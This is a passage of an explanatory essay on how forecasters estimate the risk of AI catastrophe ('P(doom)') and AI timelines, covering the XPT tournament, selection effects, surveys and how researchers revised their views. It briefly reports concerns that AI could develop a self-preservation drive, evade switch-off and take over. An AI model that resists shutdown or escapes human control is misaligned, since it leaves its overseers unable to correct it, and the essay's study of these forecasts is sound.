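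People who gave a high figure for one risk also tended to give high figures for the others, even when the risks had no obvious connection. Karger thinks they may share a belief about how fragile the world is. They may also be pessimists, like the Americans who overestimated both how common red hair is and how dangerous COVID-19 is. Or the risks may be linked, since powerful AI could make engineered pandemics or nuclear war more likely. Karger doesn't think the XPT data can show which explanation is right. It would help to compare forecasts of risks that AI can hardly affect, such as asteroid strikes or deaths from lightning. If people with a high P(doom) also gave high figures for these, the most likely explanation would be a general tendency to overestimate rare events.

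### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that the groups would persuade each other. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

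If each group had considered the other's judgement as good as its own, both should have ended up somewhere in the middle. Averaging the logarithms of their starting odds gives about 1.8%. The experts moved just over halfway to this figure, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from it.

Even the change in the experts' estimates may not have come from persuasion. Karger notes that AI safety was in the news at the time, which might have reassured them. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the median could have fallen because worried experts left. Karger suspects that they would not have changed their minds much, but still calls the dropouts a big problem for measuring change. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

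The format probably made agreement harder, since participants argued in online comment threads without calls or a moderator. Karger, who read along, thought some exchanges were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. One participant recalled that by the time the experts met the superforecasters, everyone had been taking part for months and effort was flagging. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because 22 people in a later collaboration argued only about AI, for much longer, and still reached little agreement.

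### Near and distant forecasts

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts for AI would be.

Karger and colleagues favour an explanation based on bounded rationality, in which people have limited time and attention and so don't weigh every clue as Bayes' rule requires. Forecasters have good reason to be careful when their forecasts will be checked in two years. When the date is further off, they risk less embarrassment, and it becomes easier to look only for evidence that supports what they already think. This would also explain why months of debate changed so little. But the same applies to sceptics, because someone who puts extinction by 2100 at one in a billion won't be corrected any sooner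 than someone who puts it at 50%.

Someone who sincerely believes that progress is accelerating would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to double every year, and another expects it to grow by half every year. They disagree only modestly about next year, predicting 2 times and 1.5 times today's level, but for 20 years from now they predict about a million times and about 3,300 times. Karger has similarly said that it is very hard to tell near the beginning of a curve whether it is exponential.

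The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of a distortion, because the organisers could compare them with the forecasts others gave, and participants earned money for getting them right. They resemble AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than those colleagues did. Someone with a P(doom) of 20% who wrongly believes that most informed people are at 10% will feel less pressure to reconsider than someone who knows that most are at 1%. However, the overestimates don't explain how that person arrived at 20%. People commonly assume that others share their views, and anyone who works among worried colleagues sees a misleading sample.

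Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give low estimates. Among the fifth who did this best, the median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, although that group included only five experts. Hadshar suggests giving such people more weight if those who predict other forecasters well also tend to be accurate about the distant future.

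There are reasons to doubt that it does here. Superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. And a person who assumes that everyone thinks alike will score well just by holding a common opinion. (That can't explain everything, since the best-scoring superforecasters were well below their own group's median.)

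### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Four of the questions were about what AI systems would be able to do. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

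| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

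Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Together, they probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by odds closer to those from a single question, between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the combined odds would be about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

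The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI did progress rapidly. Two of the tournament's climate questions support this suspicion, because climate experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the medians were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, but the real amount was 0.01 million.

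Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. More importantly for P(doom), accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

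The superforecasters' low estimates are weak evidence that the experts are biased, because superforecasters have not so far proved to be better judges in this tournament. On AI, they underestimated progress. These results also don't show that the experts' 3% estimate is correct, because good forecasters held every kind of view, and predicting a test score is very different from predicting what happens once AI can outwit people.

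A survey after the tournament asked respondents for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. The same respondents' unconditional medians were 0.225% and 2%. So even if recent progress convinced everyone that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, these answers suggest the groups' medians would still differ by a factor of six. Underestimating AI progress can explain part of the superforecasters' low figure, but most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI exists.

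These answers also suggest that both groups' overall estimates were too low by their own standards. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. If AGI has at least an even chance of arriving by 2070 and would then bring a 1% risk, the overall risk must be at least 0.5%, but the superforecasters said 0.225%. By the same reasoning, the experts should have said at least 3%, but they said 2%. This isn't conclusive, because the two questions defined advanced AI differently and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. Asking people to assume AGI may also have inflated their estimates by making extinction easier to picture.

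### Who joins the field

Neither the superforecasters nor the experts in the XPT were a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also thought some of the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to prevent a catastrophe to spend months on forecasts. The experts had closer ties to the safety community. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

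Selection of this kind can produce a large difference between groups even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 900 researchers put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. People who see a serious danger are more likely to work on it, so suppose also that 2% of the first group and 60% of the second go into AI safety. The field then has 18 members at 1% and 60 at 20%, so its median estimate is 20%, while the median among all 1,000 researchers is 1%.

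The field's median also gives very little information about how many researchers originally held the higher view. If only 40 of the thousand had started at 20%, 24 of them would join the field, along with about 19 of the others, and the median would still be 20%. It would also be 20% if 400 had started there. An outsider who hears that "most safety researchers" think the risk is high therefore can't tell whether 4% or 40% of the people who have considered the question hold that view.

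Selection can lower estimates in other groups. If half of the 100 worried researchers refuse to help build AI, the average estimate among researchers still willing to do so falls from 2.9% to 2.0%. A poll of people who build AI for a living may therefore miss some of those most convinced of the danger.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers. Their worry may be justified, but they would have started out worried whether or not AI was dangerous. Their initial worry therefore adds no evidence about the risk, though what they later find in their research does.

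In polls, safety workers give much higher estimates than other experts. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. At an effective altruist summit on existential security, the median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100. The closest comparison for the summit poll is the 6% that the XPT's experts gave for extinction from any cause. The 2021 survey has no close equivalent, because its question also covers futures in which everybody survives but humanity achieves far less than it might have.

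These polls can't show how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from learning or conformity after people join. To find out, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they enter the field and again several years later, including the estimates of people who have since left.

### Knowing the arguments

Perhaps outsiders give lower estimates because they don't know the case for higher ones. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms, but did not ask for a P(doom).

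The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry researchers 2.7. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

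Many of the experts didn't know the safety literature. One of its central ideas, instrumental convergence, is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as their own survival. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The respondents who knew least about such concepts were the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

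The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety concepts makes experts sceptical is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried, so including even a few of them would produce some correlation. They were also less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could likewise attribute their worry to unfamiliarity.

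Field's survey included a small experiment that should have been a better test. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, which included an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. None of the passages had a clear effect on people's views. Russell's argument might have moved respondents whose views reflected unfamiliarity with the subject, and Aschenbrenner's account might have moved those susceptible to vivid stories. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, and a short excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

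About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their averages are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

### Top concerns and severity ratings

People's greatest worries don't always match their own estimates of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries, and covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities.

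For each risk they knew about professionally, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If governments and companies did nothing new, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. But this threshold is far below extinction, or even the XPT's threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, so the figures can't be used as a P(doom).

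The experts' estimates may also be too high. People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are offered, and an even spread over five levels would put 20% on catastrophe for every risk. The highest average in the study was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The experts clearly distinguished between risks, so they weren't just dividing the points equally, but the format could have raised the smaller figures. Experts also rated only risks within their own expertise. If people specialise in the dangers that worry them most, the selection that affects AI safety as a whole would recur for each of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be more concerned than experts in general.

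Each expert also picked three top concerns from the full list, which included risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power. Both were also near the top for severity. But relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, came 8th among the top concerns and 20th for severity. Anyone who used the list of concerns as a guide to expected harm would rank this risk far too high, judging by the specialists' own ratings.

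Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may partly explain the mismatch. Overreliance is easy to notice in everyday life, even for people who don't study it. The researchers also suggest that experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, in which case the mismatch wouldn't be a mistake. The two lists came from different people and different questions. Since the data are public, someone could compare the two answers for only the experts who rated the severity of overreliance. If those specialists also ranked it high as a concern but low for severity, lack of expertise could not explain the mismatch.

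Astronomical suffering has no clear place in any of these comparisons. The XPT's main questions were about deaths. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems among their 24 risks, but their severity scale measured harm only to people, property, institutions and the environment. They told experts to adapt the human rights column, which several found so difficult that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

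## Records of how researchers' forecasts have moved

Following the same people over several years can show how their estimates changed after the first one, which a single poll can't. It doesn't show why they changed. The reason could be evidence, a frightening demonstration, a new job or a friend's opinion. A useful starting point is how an ideal reasoner's estimates would move.

### Which changes are foreseeable

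Today's estimate should be the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so someone who can foresee a rise should make it now. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, Carlsmith gives an example involving GPT-6, a model that was then hypothetical. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would have a P(doom) of 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their P(doom) today should be

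0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If they say 10% because nothing alarming has happened yet, they are waiting for news they already expect.

The rule applies to the average change, so people can often predict the direction of their next one. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper should predict that they will become more confident. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

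Nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will ever grow *x* times as large. Someone at 5%, for example, should see at most a 50% chance of later reaching 10%. Their other possible estimates can't be below zero, so a higher chance would push the average above 5%, and that average has to equal their current estimate. A sceptic who puts doom at one in five million should be at least 99.99% sure of never reaching 0.2%. The same limit applies to a pessimist's probability of survival. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, because their probability of survival would have grown a hundredfold.

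Sceptics can check their estimates against how they expect to update. Suppose someone's P(doom) is below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for doom. If they see a 10% chance that one will, and would then move to 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.1% to today's estimate, so their current figure is too low.

Some people with low estimates should still expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them. The risk of death is therefore 8%. There will be a sign after one mile if there is no waterfall. The passenger will probably see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

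Forecasters' P(doom) can rise because they become more confident that advanced AI is coming, but only up to a limit. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of such AI by 2070 at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, which implies a risk of about 8% if the AI arrives. Complete certainty that it was coming would have raised his estimate only to about 8%. He later went above 10%, so he must also have changed his mind about how dangerous the AI would be.

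### Fear that comes late

Carlsmith recalls that when he first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he accepted the arguments but couldn't picture the outcome. He could imagine the charred cities of a nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, the colleague said "whirling knives". For years he took his lack of fear as a reason for doubt, because he thought a gut feeling could be wiser than an argument.

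Carlsmith came to trust his gut less because it kept reacting to things he had already predicted. In April 2023, for example, researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made Carlsmith feel more likely to be living in a simulation, although he had already been nearly certain that someone would build such a thing.

Soon after publishing his 5% estimate, he noticed that it implied he would feel about 92% sure everything would be fine if he saw machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate.

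Carlsmith used a prediction of his own fear as a guide to the risk. He recognises that this can mislead, since people with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his future self anyway, because by then he will have seen much more of what AI is like.

That is a good reason to defer to the future self's knowledge, but not necessarily to the fear. If a superintelligent machine would terrify people whether or not it was safe, their terror is no evidence that it is dangerous. Imagining the encounter can still show someone that they never really believed their own estimate. Carlsmith's revision could therefore be a correction, a severity effect or both, and he can't tell which by introspection. He notes that in 2021 he should have put the chance of later doubling his estimate below 50%.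 Perhaps he then received enough worrying evidence to justify doubling it, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong.

Seeing something up close can also make it less frightening than it should be. Carlsmith points out that people get used to things quickly. An AI that wins a mathematics olympiad may have sounded alarming in advance, but when it arrives, the viewer's daily life is much the same as before.

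### Too much movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the no-drift rule into a test that works even when nobody knows what the right estimate would have been. It compares how far estimates move with how much uncertainty disappears. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

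expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To see why, take a single change from p to a new estimate r. The rule requires the average of r to be p, so the average of (r − p)² is the average of r² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of r(1 − r), is the same. Adding up the changes gives the result for any number of steps.

Suppose someone's P(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. Each change is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the four changes add up to a total movement of 0.16. The forecaster started and finished at 10%, so their uncertainty has not fallen. Even if they had learned for certain whether doom was coming, their uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.09.

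A perfectly rational person could follow the same path by chance, even though it looks like strong evidence of bias. Someone at 10% can have at most a one in three chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% can have at most a seven in nine chance of falling to 10%. The whole path therefore has a probability of at most about 7%. Among a few hundred rational forecasters, several might follow it, and they might be the ones who attract attention. A one-way change is no better proof of bias, because any move towards 50% increases uncertainty. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% counts as excess movement, but the two sides of the equation only have to match on average, and another forecaster's fall from 10% to 5% would cancel most of the excess.

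A proper test needs many people and many questions with different outcomes. A thousand forecasters answering one question about AI would not be enough, because they would see the same news and a single real surprise could move them all. Each person also needs to answer the same question at regular intervals, with the same deadline each time. Most public statements of P(doom) don't meet this last requirement.

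Still, it would be worth measuring how much researchers' estimates swing from day to day. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, while on others the case for doom sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations are salient on different days. If someone swings between 5% and 20%, each swing adds 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to their total movement. A rational person starting at 5% should expect no more than 0.0475 of movement over their whole life, and someone with these swings would exceed that on the third one.

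### Researchers who changed their minds

The best-known changes were reported with too few numbers for any such calculation. Hinton left Google in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that. One of his main reasons was that many copies of a digital model can share what each learns, which human brains can't do.

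Hinton's forecast can seem to change depending on which of his estimates is reported. In June 2024, speaking at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he said that his own impression was a risk above 50%, but that he arrived at 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. Someone who heard only the first number one year and only the second the next would wrongly conclude that he had become much less worried.

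Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also changed his position in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That July he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He cited a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two figures gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his total.

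In an essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio wrote that he had seen arguments about AI risk before but hadn't taken them seriously enough, and that it is hard to accept that your life's work could be harmful. If he is right about himself, his earlier lack of concern was partly a bias that ChatGPT helped him overcome. But people who change their minds often attribute their old view to psychology and their new one to evidence. A researcher who became less worried could just as easily say that fear had biased their earlier view.

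Yudkowsky's pessimism followed a different course. In April 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and might as well try to fail with dignity. His main reasons were the lack of progress in alignment research and the lack of serious effort elsewhere. The post appeared days before the striking AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2 were announced, so they can't have prompted it. He started campaigning to persuade the general public later, so he wasn't adjusting his view to suit a new audience. But he had spent two decades on the problem, and disappointment with his own work could have made him too gloomy about everyone else's.

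| Researcher | Reason given | Vivid event nearby | Job or audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, after 2021 | His estimate implied less fear than he expected to feel | None at first | No change |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Alignment research was failing | Two major models, days later | Wider audience from 2023 |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI might be a decade away | ChatGPT | Remained a professor but turned to safety research |
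| Hinton, 2023 | Digital minds can share what they learn | GPT-4 | Left Google |

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a larger change to his forecast. In December 2023 he put his P(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Going from 20% to 80% requires evidence 16 times as likely in a doomed world as in one that isn't. At 20%, he should have seen at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%. During those two years ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, but he also went from graduate student to head of a safety organisation. The two figures can't show how much each contributed.

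Falls in researchers' forecasts are harder to find than rises. The median among the XPT's AI experts fell during the tournament, but perhaps only because worried experts dropped out. People whose worry fades may stop discussing the subject, while a famous scientist who becomes alarmed makes headlines, so a list of well-known conversions is bound to contain more rises than falls. Researchers may also leave their forecasts unchanged because changing their minds in public is embarrassing. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, status and loyalty to a side do more to slow such changes than respect for earlier calculations does.

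### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, are much better documented. They affect P(doom) but are not a substitute for it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters judged a global AI-related catastrophe roughly five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If someone accepts that ratio and puts the risk with slow progress at *r*, tripling their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% raises their overall estimate from 1.8*r* to 3.4*r*, which is slightly less than double.

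The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has repeatedly published forecasts that use several milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company prefer a fully automated research team to the best human researchers working without AI.

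| Published | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder: rapid self-improvement by AI in 2028 | Later (from 2027) |
| December 2025 | The group's new model: autonomous coding in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 | Later |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder in mid-2028 | Sooner (from late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly sooner |
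| November 2026 | All the update's authors: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Much sooner |

The first change happened before *AI 2027* came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed. The December dates come from The Independent and leave out differences within the group. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was then late 2029, not the 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

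The AI 2027 group has twice moved its forecast of catastrophe later, which it probably would not have done if it simply wanted to frighten people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the group's scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. They had added two new ways of forecasting automated coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

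The November change was largely a response to a METR report on Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one index. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

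METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the *extra* speed came from AI itself. The part of the speed-up due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats this figure as the most important. The group's model had given it a probability of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. But METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain. The result would be 1.45 if AI were responsible for only half the extra speed, and 1.08 if the index had sped up only 1.1 times.

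The no-drift rule allows large changes after unlikely news, so a large revision after such a surprise isn't a sign of irrationality. In August, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Suppose he had planned to move to 95% if an event he gave a 4% chance happened. His estimates in all other cases would have had to average about 48% to balance it, which is reasonable.

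Lifland and colleagues supported the new forecast with several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolated from Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and another extrapolated from the number of research tasks the company has automated. Several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

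*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too fast. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but notes that they concern the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already expected that, and think a lack of data from other fields will then hold AI back. METR's report contains no evidence against this view. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check that claim.

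Other forecasters moved at about the same time. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and described AI speeding up research as a possible runaway loop. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists more people who reconsidered after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September, according to Axios, so he may know things that outsiders don't. But revisions prompted by the same report are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics who had not moved.

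### Measured progress and vivid events

Kokotajlo wrote that the November forecast made him feel fear, sadness and anger. His feelings don't explain the forecast, because the measurement came first and he had previously moved his dates both earlier and later. A change that follows a new product is harder to judge, since people can learn from a release as well as be shaken by it.

The best guide to whether a new model justifies changing a forecast is what the person had expected. Hinton and Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades away, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 were news to them. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, so a similar release should have affected him much less. Someone who thought the newest model would probably be about this good can't use its arrival to justify a large change in their forecast.

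A new model release doesn't always make researchers more alarmed. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, checked an earlier argument for very fast progress against METR's measurements of how long a task AI could complete. Under that argument, models might by then have managed tasks that take a person eight hours. They had not, and there had been no very large jumps. Task length was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days or so but well short of the fastest scenario.

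Surveys of ordinary AI researchers are also evidence against the idea that vivid releases drive estimates. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the median estimates of extinction risk stayed the same. Because respondents tend to answer in round numbers, the medians could hide a modest rise, but not a large, widespread one.

Forecasts of AI progress show a more suspicious pattern, in that most have been too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters were the furthest behind, as they had been in the XPT. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In Planned Obsolescence's *i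 underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts made on 14 January for the year already looked much too conservative a month later.

The "again" in that title points to the kind of repeated error that the no-drift rule is meant to prevent. A forecaster who has been too slow several times should expect to be too slow next time and adjust in advance. However, many of these misses reflect the same surprise, and *AI 2027* missed in the other direction. Forecasters also sometimes revise their estimates without any news. One forecaster discussing *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave their own medians, then changed them to slightly longer timelines after thinking more carefully, and conceded that their views weren't very stable.

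People who underestimated AI's progress have a reason to raise their P(doom) to the extent that it depends on how fast AI advances. But their error is little evidence about whether powerful AI can be controlled, so it doesn't prove that they also underestimate the chance of catastrophe.

### Whether clarity should bring relief

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that people should usually expect to become less worried about a speculative risk as they understand it better. A reasonable person who first hears a plausible argument that something threatens humanity might see a 10% chance that the danger is real, which leaves a 90% chance that a full understanding would reassure them. For example, many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s feared catastrophe from overpopulation, and the fear later proved exaggerated.

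Some risks are easier to study than others. If researchers can investigate ten threats that each start at 10%, they will probably dismiss about nine. A threat that nobody can analyse stays at 10%, and may look like the worst on the list because nobody could rule it out. Garfinkel's argument suggests that AI's high position could partly reflect how hard it is to study.

This is compatible with the no-drift rule, because a 90% chance of falling to zero and a 10% chance of rising to 100% average out to 10%. So the argument doesn't show that 10% is too high for someone who lacks that understanding, but it is a reason not to treat a fear's survival as strong evidence that the fear is justified.

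The strength of that evidence depends on how easily research could have disproved the danger. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real, and that three years of research had a 50% chance of disproving it if it was not. If the research has not disproved it, their estimate should now be about 18%. If the chance of disproving it was only 10%, their estimate should be about 11%.

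Uneventful years are weak evidence in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine: that each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and that it has none. Someone who starts out giving the dangerous theory a 50% probability should still give it 48.5% after three weapons and no strike. If each AI release carried a 2% risk under the pessimists' theory, 20 releases without a disaster would lower a 50% probability to about 40%. Many pessimists expect the danger only once AI surpasses humans, so a harmless release before then should hardly change their estimates.

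Many prominent researchers have grown more worried since 2023, but this doesn't show that Garfinkel's prediction has failed. AI is only one case, and his own figures allow for one such fear in ten to be justified. His prediction is also about what happens when people find out how large the danger is, and they haven't found out yet. They have learned a great deal about how fast AI is advancing, which in Carlsmith's example corresponds to passing the place where the reassuring sign should have been, but they know much less about the size of the waterfall. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that no such plan is possible.

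## Trials of methods for correcting the estimates

Researchers have tested many ways of trying to correct estimates shifted by frightening outcomes, vivid stories or badly chosen questions. They have mostly run these tests on ordinary topics such as election results or oil prices, because they needed to know the right answers. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, Tetlock and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how much the methods behind superforecasting improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

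### Practice and training

In calibration training, people answer factual questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who was right only 70% of the time when they said 90% learns to say 90% less often. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

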